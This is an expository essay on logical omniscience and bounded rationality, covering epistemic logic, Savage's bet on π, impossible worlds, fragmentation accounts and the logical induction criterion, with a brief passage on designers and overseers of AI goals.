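# Logical non-omniscience and the specification of goals for bounded agents

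## What logical omniscience means and why bounded agents lack it

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows, or is certain of, every logical consequence of what it believes. No person or machine meets this standard. For example, a chess player can know the rules and see the position without knowing whether White can force a win. The rules and the position settle the answer, but the player has not calculated it. The standard theories of knowledge, probability and rational choice nonetheless describe logically omniscient agents, and those theories supply much of the vocabulary people use to discuss the goals of AI systems.

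In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a chess player making a move that lets the opponent give checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake afterwards: the bishop can go here, that leaves only two replies, and each of them loses. The player already knew how bishops move and would learn nothing new from this, so the problem is not quite ordinary ignorance. Schwarz calls it a problem of access. The player had the information but had not put it together in a form they could act on.

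### Entailment and closure

A statement A entails a statement B if A cannot be true while B is false. For example, "this figure is a square with sides of three centimetres" entails "this figure has an area of nine square centimetres". A set of beliefs is closed under entailment if it contains everything its members jointly entail. An agent is logically omniscient if the set of everything it knows or believes is closed under entailment. A logical truth, such as "either it is raining or it is not", follows without any premises, so a logically omniscient agent also knows every logical truth, including those that would take a thousand pages to write out.

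A logically omniscient agent need not know everything. It may have no idea whether it is raining in Amsterdam. It may also hold false beliefs, in which case it believes whatever follows from them too. If two of its beliefs contradict each other, it believes every statement, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. People, by contrast, hold inconsistent beliefs and still remain moderately rational, as Solaki (2017) observes in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*.

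The definition of π and the rules of arithmetic determine every one of its digits. Many schoolchildren can recite the 12th, and a laptop can compute the 87,653rd in a moment. No computer that anyone could build would reach the 10¹⁰⁰th, because the known methods need roughly 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A logically omniscient agent knows all three digits without computing them.

### How epistemic logic builds the assumption in

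Epistemic logic treats "knows that" as an operator with its own rules. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid its foundations in the 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. On this analysis, an agent knows A if A is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but cannot see whether a silent dog is there as well. Two worlds fit what Zoe hears, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. Zoe knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know that there is a dog, since one of the worlds has none.

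If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, it is a 7 in both the world with the dog and the world without it, because arithmetic does not vary between worlds. By the definition, Zoe then knows that the digit is a 7, even if she has never heard of π.

The same result comes out of the axioms. Write KA for "the agent knows that A", and A → B for "if A, then B". Every system that defines knowledge by possible worlds in this way contains an axiom and a rule:

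- K(A → B) → (KA → KB). An agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B.
- If A is a theorem of the system, then so is KA. An agent knows every logical truth.

Suppose the agent knows A, and A entails B. Then A → B is a theorem. The agent knows A → B by the rule, and therefore knows B by the axiom. This derivation holds however long the proof from A to B is.

The axiom is harmless when applied once. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain calls for a raincoat, takes a raincoat. Solaki, whose example this is, argues that a theory of real agents has to keep this everyday competence. But a long proof consists of steps no harder than that one, so an agent that keeps taking every easy step open to it ends up knowing everything that its beliefs entail. Forbidding one particular step therefore cannot solve the problem. Real reasoners differ because each step uses up time,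 memory or patience, and they run out. Weakening the closure condition does not help much either. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven versions of it, and even a modest one, on which anyone who knows A also knows "A or B" for any B, implies that people know things about matters they have never thought about.

Hintikka described the problem in 1962, though not under its present name. He warned that a person may know one thing and fail to see that it entails another, especially when both are complicated. But he kept the rules and reinterpreted them. Under his reinterpretation, if p entails q, someone who knows p and persists in claiming not to know q is in an indefensible position, because an argument that the person would accept leads from p to q. Jago finds this either false or empty. It is false if it depends on arguments that people would actually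 accept, since some sentences are too long for anyone to parse. If "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, the reinterpretation is just the claim that whatever follows can be proved, which gives no reason to think that the rules describe knowledge.

Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, called the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken". He proposed letting agents entertain worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate would then have in mind a world where their move is safe. Schwarz asks what such a world could be like, since the player believes neither that the bishop cannot move nor that the threat needs no reply. This seems a good objection, at least for cases like chess, where the person knows each fact but has failed to combine them.

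Some philosophers defend logical omniscience as an idealisation, like the frictionless planes of physics. Solaki replies that there is no theoretical or empirical reason to think that human reasoning ever settles into perfect rationality. The comparison also fails because ignoring friction only slightly changes the predicted motion of a sledge on ice, while ignoring calculation removes the entire difficulty of finding the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π.

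### Logical and empirical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, and an onlooker who knows exactly which program it runs. The onlooker may still be unsure of the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and they have not done the calculation. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, and somebody has to look at the coin to remove it. The onlooker can reduce their uncertainty about the digit by thinking alone, because it concerns what follows from things they already know. This kind of uncertainty is called logical. Most practical questions involve both kinds. Whether a bridge will stand depends on the soil, which engineers have to sample, and on what their equations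 imply for soil of that kind, which they have to compute.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π and expects that readers, who don't know it, will give each candidate a credence of about 1/10. That is surely sensible, but the laws of probability forbid it. If A entails B, they require an agent's credence in B to be at least as high as its credence in A. Suppose again that the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is a 7, because the digit could not possibly be anything else. So an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument, with an earlier digit of π, to show that ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Credences that obey the laws of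 probability are called coherent, and in this respect coherence already includes logical omniscience.

The best-known argument for requiring coherence is about bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. By those credences, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so someone who buys both spends $1.20 to collect $1, whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee the agent a loss.

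The argument is harder to apply to a digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7, and a person whose credence in that is 1/10 sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is a 7. That person loses 90 cents in every possible world, which is formally a sure loss like the one over the rain. But a bookmaker would have to know the digit to arrange this loss on purpose, and no bookmaker does. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect their reasoner only against betting strategies that a computer could find efficiently.

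Standard decision theory also uses a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is, and the theory recommends the option with the highest average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most formal models of decision making assume a person who knows everything that follows from his commitments and from the options available. The statistician Leonard Savage complained that the theory therefore requires anyone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it first.

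### Why the calculation may never get done

Every person, firm and computer is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing power. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that economists replace their perfectly rational "economic man" with such agents. Limited time is only one reason an agent may not know the consequences of its beliefs. Ian Hacking's 1967 article *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* distinguished three situations: a person may know a method for finding the answer but need too much time or effort to use it, may know no method, or may face a problem for which no method is possible.

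Formulas exist for the remote digits of π, but applying one could take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. How much computation is too much depends on the stakes. If the prize is a cent, even the 87,653rd digit may not be worth switching on a laptop to find. Computer scientists use a stricter standard and call a problem intractable if every method of solving it takes a number of steps that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Chess on ever larger boards is an example. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins on an n by n board takes time exponential in n, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only a slightly larger board.

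For more than 350 years, mathematicians had no method for deriving Fermat's Last Theorem, although they accepted principles that turned out to entail it. Checking one number after another could have refuted the theorem but never proved it. When Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, mathematicians learned something, as Jago remarks, even though deduction is supposed to add nothing to its premises. The distinction between having a method that takes a lot of computation and having no method is blurred, because one could always list every possible proof in order of length and wait for the right one. But nobody can plan for a search without knowing how long it will run or whether it will end.

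A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no computer program can answer all of them correctly. The standard example, from Alan Turing's work of 1936, is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Suppose that some program H always gave the right verdict. Then a programmer could write another program that uses H to check its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever". H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

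Logical truth is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Turing each showed in 1936 that no program can sort the sentences of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", into the logical truths and the rest. A machine can list the logical truths so that each one eventually appears, but if a sentence has not appeared yet, the machine cannot in general tell whether it ever will. A logically omniscient machine that could tell, for any sentence, whether it knows that sentence could do this impossible sorting, so no such machine can exist, however much time and memory it has.

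### Designers, systems and overseers

Giving an AI system a goal involves at least three parties, all of them bounded. A designer states the objective, which may be a reward, a utility function or a written instruction. The system pursues that objective, and an overseer, who is sometimes also the designer, checks whether the system is doing what the designer wanted.

The designer of a chess program can define checkmate in a paragraph and still be unable to list the moves that lead to it. A program given that definition has to choose a move before its clock runs out, usually without having worked out which move is best. A spectator may be unable to tell whether the move wins or loses the game. The designer does want checkmate, but a looser objective, such as an instruction to raise a company's profits, may entail conduct that the designer would reject if someone had worked out the consequences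 far enough to notice it.

Overseers are falling behind even in mathematics, where a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 377 proofs, with 722 accompanying papers. Three days later, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that mathematicians would probably need months, if not years, to take stock of them. About 42% of the papers came with versions in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof line by line. But the software checks the statement as it is written in Lean, and Johan Commelin, who directs a digital library of such proofs, pointed out that a human expert still has to read the code to see whether it states the same theorem as the paper.

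## Where expected utility theory assumes it, and attempts to drop the assumption

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory the form that most economists and philosophers still use. An agent considers a list of states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, and a list of acts. Each act has a consequence in every state. Each state has a probability, and each consequence has a utility. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only two states, two acts and four consequences. The theory assumes a lot of logical knowledge, which is easy to overlook in a problem this small.

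### Probabilities, states and acts

If A entails B, the probability axioms imply that P(A) ≤ P(B). B can be true with or without A, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). Because A entails B, "A and B" is true in exactly the cases where A is true, so the first term equals P(A), and the second cannot be negative. This proof holds however hard it is to discover that A entails B. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, say that a set of credences "respects" an entailment if it satisfies this inequality.

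Expected utility theory also assumes logical omniscience by requiring every state to be logically possible. This excludes no state that matters to a bet on the weather. But if a certain digit of π is 7, it excludes every state in which that digit is 3, and a person who has not calculated the digit would want to consider some of those states.

An act is a function from states to consequences, and the theory assumes that the agent knows this function. A chess player whose opponent is a computer program with published code may know exactly which program it is, and so have no doubt about the state. The program and the player's plan together determine how the game will end, but the player may still have no idea whether sacrificing the queen wins. So the agent needs to know what its acts would lead to in each state, as well as having sensible probabilities for the states.

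### Savage's bet on π and Watson's bomb

Savage's complaint about betting on π comes from *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose a person will win a dollar for naming a remote digit of π, which happens to be a 7. The digit is a 7 in every state, so the expected winnings are $1 for saying "seven" and $0 for any other answer, whatever probabilities the person gives to the states. The theory therefore permits only the right answer. A real person would have to compute the digit to be sure of giving that answer. Savage pointed out that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize, and Hacking opened his 1967 article with the complaint.

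The result becomes stranger if computing the digit is itself one of the acts and costs 20 cents. Computing and then answering yields 80 cents in every state, which is less than the dollar for saying "seven" straight away. So the theory requires an answer that the person can find only by computing, yet ranks computing below giving that answer immediately. Someone who gave each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10 would value a guess at 10 cents and the computation at 80, and would sensibly choose to compute.

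Elga and Rayo illustrate this with an example. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours, and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the solution on a nearby note, which would take very little effort to read. Obviously Watson may read it. But the solution is a logical truth, so expected utility theory represents him as already certain of it. On that assumption, reading the note would take some effort and gain him nothing, so he ought to answer without looking.

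A defender of the theory could say that it describes an ideal reasoner and that Watson falls short of the ideal. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, has some sympathy with this defence. A car is better the closer it comes to perfect efficiency, though no car reaches it, and perhaps credences are likewise better the closer they come to coherence. But he finds a difficulty that has little to do with human weakness. Suppose a logician has proved a fairly complicated theorem and checked the proof several times, and is offered the chance to bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $500,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in ten million, and people make too many mistakes, even in simple arithmetic, for her to assume that.

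Christensen then strengthens the reasons for doubt. A trusted colleague tells the logician that somebody has drugged her coffee and that the drug makes 99% of people reason badly without noticing. Even if she is in the unaffected 1% and her proof is flawless, she should now be less confident in the theorem. Coherence requires her to remain certain. She may be able to do so, but it would be unreasonable, so the theory looks doubtful even as an ideal for people who have evidence that they may have reasoned badly.

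### Requiring only the obvious entailments

The simplest fix is to assign credences to sentences and drop the requirement that they be coherent. Watson can then have a low credence in the sentence that solves Moriarty's problem, which makes the note worth reading.

Elga and Rayo point out that without the coherence requirement, expected utility is no longer well defined, because a person can describe the same act in several ways. For a pianist pressing a key with the left hand, "use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" pick out the same finger, but incoherent credences may give the two descriptions different expected utilities. The theory would then need a rule for choosing between descriptions. Dropping coherence also permits too much. Watson could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational in anyone who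 understands the word "and".

It is therefore tempting to require people to respect obvious entailments, like the one from "sunny and windy" to "sunny", and to excuse them from the rest. Elga and Rayo show that this fails for credences as it does for knowledge. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next, and write q(A) for the agent's credence in A. If the agent respects every link, then

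q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The agent respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if the chain fills a thousand pages. In most proofs some lines depend on several earlier ones, but one can turn such a proof into a chain by letting each sentence be the conjunction of all the lines so far. Every entailment in first-order logic has a proof made of elementary steps. So if all those steps count as obvious, anyone who respects every obvious entailment respects every entailment there is.

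A slightly weaker requirement would let credence fall by up to 0.01 at each step, so that q(B) ≥ q(A) − 0.01 whenever A obviously entails B. An agent that is certain of a premise must then have a credence of at least 0.90 in anything that follows from it in ten steps, and at least 0.50 after fifty. After a hundred steps the lower limit is 0, so the agent may be certain of the premise and equally certain that its consequence is false.

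Some tolerance is reasonable for long proofs. A person with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each of a hundred steps has only about a 37% chance of finishing without one. But the rule also allows mistakes in the simplest inferences. Watson could have a credence of 0.51 in "sunny and windy" and 0.50 in "sunny". A bookmaker could then sell him a $1 ticket on "sunny and windy" for 51 cents and buy from him a $1 ticket on "sunny" for 50 cents. Whenever Watson's ticket pays, so does the bookmaker's, so Watson loses at least a cent, and the bookmaker needs to know only what "and" means to arrange this.

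*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, 2012) discusses a more flexible kind of tolerance, based on measuring how incoherent an agent is. One such measure divides the agent's guaranteed loss by the total stakes. The person who paid $1.20 for two $1 tickets, one on rain and one on no rain, scores 10%, and the person who sold a $1 ticket on the true digit of π for 10 cents scores 90%.

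Nobody can work out the second score without knowing the digit, and good thinking does not reliably improve it. Suppose a program that is nearly always right has a bug and reports that the digit is 3 when it is 7. Someone who sensibly trusts the program will lower their credence in 7, and their measured incoherence will go up.

### Admitting impossible states

In Hacking's version of the Dutch book argument, a bet on a digit of π pays only when somebody finds out the answer. Until then, the bettor has to allow for every answer they have not ruled out, including the impossible ones. A guaranteed loss shows that the bettor is irrational only if they would lose under every possibility they have not ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues later considered only efficient betting strategies for a similar reason.

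Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is personally possible for someone if they have not yet ruled it out by looking, reasoning or any other mental process. Each law of probability then applies to a person only once they have worked out the logical facts it depends on. For example, they have to be certain of a tautology only after they have ruled out the worlds in which it is false.

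Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B". Someone who has not noticed this can combine the truth and falsity of the three sentences in eight ways, and may have any credences in them at all. Each discovery removes some of the combinations:

| What the person has worked out | Combinations left | What their credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | No constraint |
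| C says "A or B" | 4 | Credence in C is at least that in A and that in B, and at most their sum |
| A and B also cannot both be true | 3 | Credence in C equals the sum of those in A and B |

One objection is that this theory excuses people who never think. Pettigrew replies that they are irrational if, by their own expectations, thinking would have left them better off on balance. That seems right, but there is still a difficulty about people who do think. Suppose someone has ruled out every world in which A₁ is true and A₂ is false, every world in which A₂ is true and A₃ is false, and so on along a proof. Then no world is left in which A₁ is true and Aₙ is false. So anyone still unsure whether A₁ entails Aₙ must have left open a world in which some obvious step fails. Pettigrew does not try to explain how people rule worlds out, and suggests taking the answer from the philosophers Mattias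 Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring.

Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents* (2020) adds rules for how an agent's credences can change with a limited amount of reasoning. At any one moment, the credences may fail to respect even a fairly simple entailment. But if B follows from A in two steps, a competent agent can take those steps and adjust its credence in B accordingly, whereas a conclusion a hundred steps away may take more reasoning than the agent can do. This avoids the chain argument, because the agent doesn't have to respect all the links at once.

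Limiting an agent to a number of deductive steps requires specifying what counts as a step and how many the agent can take. Pettigrew considers it an advantage of his own account that it assumes neither a fixed length of deduction nor that all logical learning consists of following the rules of a deductive system. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty when the agent hasn't been told which steps to take. If ten inferences are available at each stage, there are ten billion different sequences of ten steps, and perhaps only one of them leads to a useful conclusion.

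In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) derives the list of states from the agent's preferences, whereas ordinary theory starts with the list and looks for probabilities. Lipman's list contains whatever the agent acts as though it were taking into account. If someone pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 3, the list can contain a state in which the digit is a 3, even though no such state is logically possible. Probabilities and utilities then work in the usual way, which Lipman hopes will make this model of bounded rationality easier to apply.

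Lipman shows that this can be done under very weak conditions. The theory therefore applies widely, but it gives little basis for criticising anyone's choices. Suitable impossible states can represent an excusable mistake about a remote digit of π, but also the mistake of preferring a bet on "sunny and windy" to the same bet on "sunny". This may not matter to an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but it is more of a drawback for anyone who wants to know how a bounded agent should choose.

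### Restricting the language

In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. This made him more confident in the theory. Standard probability theory has trouble explaining why. He was already certain of the observation, and if he had been logically omniscient, as probability theory assumes, he would have known that his theory implied it as soon as he thought of the theory.

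Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argues that Einstein learned a logical fact when he learned that general relativity implied the observed advance of Mercury's perihelion. A theory of scientific reasoning therefore has to leave room for learning such facts. Garber thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

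His proposal is to use a small language made for the problem at hand. Let H be the new theory, E the observation, and N the sentence "H entails E". Within the small language, N has no internal structure, so the laws of probability cannot detect that it is a logical truth, and the scientist may give it any probability. Garber adds one rule to connect N with its meaning:

P(H and E and N) = P(H and N).

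In other words, anyone who accepts both H and that H entails E must also accept E. Garber proves that under this rule sentences like N can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, except those stating that a tautology entails a contradiction.

Learning N could raise Einstein's confidence in H, as an example with invented numbers shows. He is certain of E. He gives a probability of 0.15 to H being true and entailing E, 0.15 to H being true and not entailing E, 0.05 to H being false and entailing E, and 0.65 to H being false and not entailing E. His credence in H is therefore 0.30. When he learns N, that H entails E, he rules out the second and fourth possibilities, and his credence in H rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 0.75.

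With other starting numbers, the same discovery would have lowered his credence in H, and Garber's rule would have permitted that too. Garber also keeps logical omniscience inside the small language, so a scientist must still be certain of all its tautologies, even though the truth table for a formula with 50 basic sentences has about a quadrillion lines. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can explain how old evidence supports new theories. He thinks that standard probability theory already explains it.

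Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) restricts the language in a different way. The agent considers a limited set of sentences, and its credences have to respect only those proofs whose sentences are all in the set. So it can be unsure of a theorem if the proof passes through a lemma it has not considered. This fits the experience of following a proof, where most of the work is attending to the right intermediate sentences. But every new sentence can tighten the constraints, and once the set contains the whole proof, the agent must respect the entailment. The constraints on its credences therefore depend on which sentences are in the set, and a mathematician at work changes that set constantly.

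The statistician I. J. Good had a device, the Statistician's Stooge, that restricts what the agent knows about the question. An assistant, the stooge, knows that a bet is on a particular digit of π but tells the statistician only that it is on some digit from 0 to 9. The statistician can then coherently give each digit a probability of 1/10, because which digit the assistant has in mind is an ordinary empirical question. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss this as a way of keeping standard probability theory intact, but it works only for someone who doesn't know what the bet is about. If a person knows that the bet is on a digit of π and has half finished computing it, the device gives no guidance on what to believe until the computation is done.

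### Words, fragments and access

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to keep possible worlds and explain ignorance of logic as ignorance about words. Schwarz gives the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but they lack a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Stalnaker argues that, in the same way, a person who seems unsure of a complicated logical truth is really unsure whether a certain string of symbols expresses a truth, and those symbols could have meant something else.

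Stalnaker saw that this could not be the whole explanation, and Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain why in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Suppose someone knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that the system's rules lead from sentences that express truths to other sentences that do. These facts about words entail that every theorem expresses a truth. If the person's knowledge is closed under entailment, they must know this about every theorem, but they don't. So Stalnaker added that a mind can be fragmented. A person may have several bodies of belief, each consistent and closed under entailment, which guide their behaviour in different situations. If their beliefs about the axioms belong to one fragment and their beliefs about the rules to another, they may never draw the conclusion.

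Elga and Rayo build their decision theory on this idea. They imagine two people trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. Elga and Rayo represent such a person by a table with a separate coherent set of credences for each situation. In the row for "working on the puzzle with 'dreamt' in mind", the person is confident that the word exists, while in the row for "working on the puzzle without it in mind", the person has low credence that it does. The person should maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for their current situation. Elga and Rayo note that one could divide up an agent's values in the same way.

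In each row, the agent only needs to know how "and", "or" and "not" apply to the sentences it is attending to. Every obvious entailment can then appear in some row without all of them appearing in the same one, so there is no single set of credences that the chain argument applies to. As the agent attends to new sentences, it learns how the connectives apply to them and carries this information into the other rows.

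For example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. Write S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy". The sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true. Then he considers the part before the main "and", and sees that it is true exactly when S is. Later he works out that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. That leaves "S, and not both W and S, and W", which is a contradiction, so he turns down the bet. At each stage his credences are coherent for the situation he is in, and thinking improves them.

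Bjerring and Tang object that an agent is still logically omniscient within each fragment. If a fragment contains a few premises and a general rule such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A, then B", infer "B"), then everything the rule lets us derive from those premises is true in every world in that fragment, however many steps the derivation takes. Even two premises and the rules for two connectives can produce theorems that no ordinary person would recognise.

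If one replies that fragments are too small to hold the premises and the rule together, the theory cannot predict that someone who believes "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will conclude that it has many fountains. Bjerring and Tang also consider the reply that a person may know a rule in general but fail to recognise an instance of it. They ask what could explain this failure in someone who understands both premises and has them in mind.

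Elga and Rayo's rows contain the rules only for the sentences in view, which limits what the model demands of the agent. But a first-year logic student knows the rule for "and" in general, and denying this to save the model seems artificial. Elga and Rayo also concede that their requirement can be too strict even for two sentences. In an example they credit to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player considers whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player assigns a probability of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart, and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The model then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but many sensible players would not have worked that out.

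Schwarz (2026) finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but still too crude. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. She already knew every step, including what the words meant, so Stalnaker's point about language does not apply. Storing the steps in separate fragments does not fully explain why she needed the explanation either, because people in her position can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when they have to combine seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

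Schwarz compares the mind to a large database that stores information in many formats. Retrieval may fail because the right items are too hard to convert into the format a task needs, or because the database is poorly indexed. He would like a theory of such failures that does not assume a particular design for the mind, but he is not sure that one exists. Whether a player finds the winning move may depend on details of memory that follow no simple rule at the level of beliefs and desires.

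## How logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved statements

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. This did not prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2, but Garrabrant and colleagues recall that it tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture. It is hard to see how much they should have raised it. Accounts based on impossible states, small languages or fragmented minds all allow such a change, but none determines what the new credence should be. Garrabrant and colleagues address the problem by setting a standard for a reasoner's whole history of credences rather than for its credences at any one moment.

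### What a good method should do

Nobody had agreed on what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues began by collecting 17 requirements from earlier work. One is that the method should be computable. Another, called coherence in the limit, is that if the method ran for ever, its credences should settle on coherent values, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. This requirement doesn't constrain the credences at any finite time. Suppose a known program outputs a single number. A method could give a credence of 1 to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1", correct these credences once the program had finished, and still be coherent in the limit.

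Other requirements therefore apply while the answer is still unknown. The two credences about the program should add up to no more than 1 as soon as the reasoner sees that the two sentences cannot both be true. If the reasoner knows nothing that bears on a sentence, its credence should match how often similar sentences are true, which gives about 10% for a remote digit of π being a 7. Its credences should also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the sentences it gives a credence of 0.3 turn out to be true. It should not become certain of anything without a proof.

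No method can meet all 17 requirements. The logician Haim Gaifman wanted a reasoner's credence in a generalisation about all numbers to approach 1 as it confirms more and more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approximate credences that satisfy this requirement, avoid certainty without proof and are coherent even in a weak sense. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's requirement.

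The probability distribution that Marcus Hutter and three colleagues published in 2013 has many attractive properties, but Sawin and Demski's result implies that no program can even approximate it. A program can approximate the prior that Demski proposed in 2012. That prior is defined by a process that draws sentences at random, short ones more often, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. These probabilities are coherent in the limit, but they are not guaranteed to be sensible before the relevant contradictions are found.

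Paul Christiano designed an algorithm in 2014 for reasoners with limited computing power. If A entails B, the algorithm requires the credence in B to be at least as high as the credence in A only after somebody has proved the entailment. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, when a reasoner may suspect a connection it cannot yet prove, as was the case for anyone thinking about twin primes after Zhang's result.

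The Benford test, which Garrabrant and several others published in 2016, concerns whether an algorithm's probabilities reflect statistical patterns. Repeated exponentiation of 3 quickly produces numbers so large that no computer could work out their first digits. Benford's law suggests that about 30.1% of such numbers begin with a 1, and an algorithm passes the test if its credence that such a number begins with a 1 approaches that figure. The researchers found an algorithm that passes, but they treated coherence as a separate problem in another paper. Logical induction was an attempt to get both coherence and sensitivity to statistical patterns from a single principle.

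### The criterion

The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues limit both what the bookmaker can compute and what counts as a win.

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary market that opens once a day forever. A "day" is a numbered step and may take any amount of real time. Meanwhile, a program slowly outputs theorems. By day n, it might have output every theorem that Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner must assign good credences to the sentences the program has not yet reached.

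Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.40, the reasoner will sell anyone a share for 40 cents or buy one from them at the same price.

The bookmakers are traders, which are programs that produce a strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n is polynomial in n, for example n² or 5n³ steps. Traders can therefore run for longer on later days, but their running time may not grow exponentially.

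On any given day, many of the sentences a trader holds are undecided, so its wealth depends on how they turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every world still open. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is open on day n if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and every theorem emitted so far is true in it. An open world may contain a contradiction nobody has yet discovered, like the worlds Hintikka wanted to admit. As the program emits more theorems, fewer worlds remain open.

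Write Vₙ(w) for the total value, on day n and in world w, of a trader's cash and shares, if it began with nothing and could borrow. The trader exploits the market if both of these conditions hold:

- There is some number b such that Vₙ(w) ≥ −b on every day n and in every world w open on that day.
- There is no number B such that Vₙ(w) ≤ B on every day n and in every world w open on that day.

A trader exploits a sequence of prices if it never risks more than a fixed amount and there is no limit to what it might be worth. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

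Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 45 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 85 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 15 cents. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day. It would gain $150 in 1,000 days, and its gains would grow without limit, without it ever being in debt in any open world. No logical inductor can keep the combined price a fixed amount below $1 forever.

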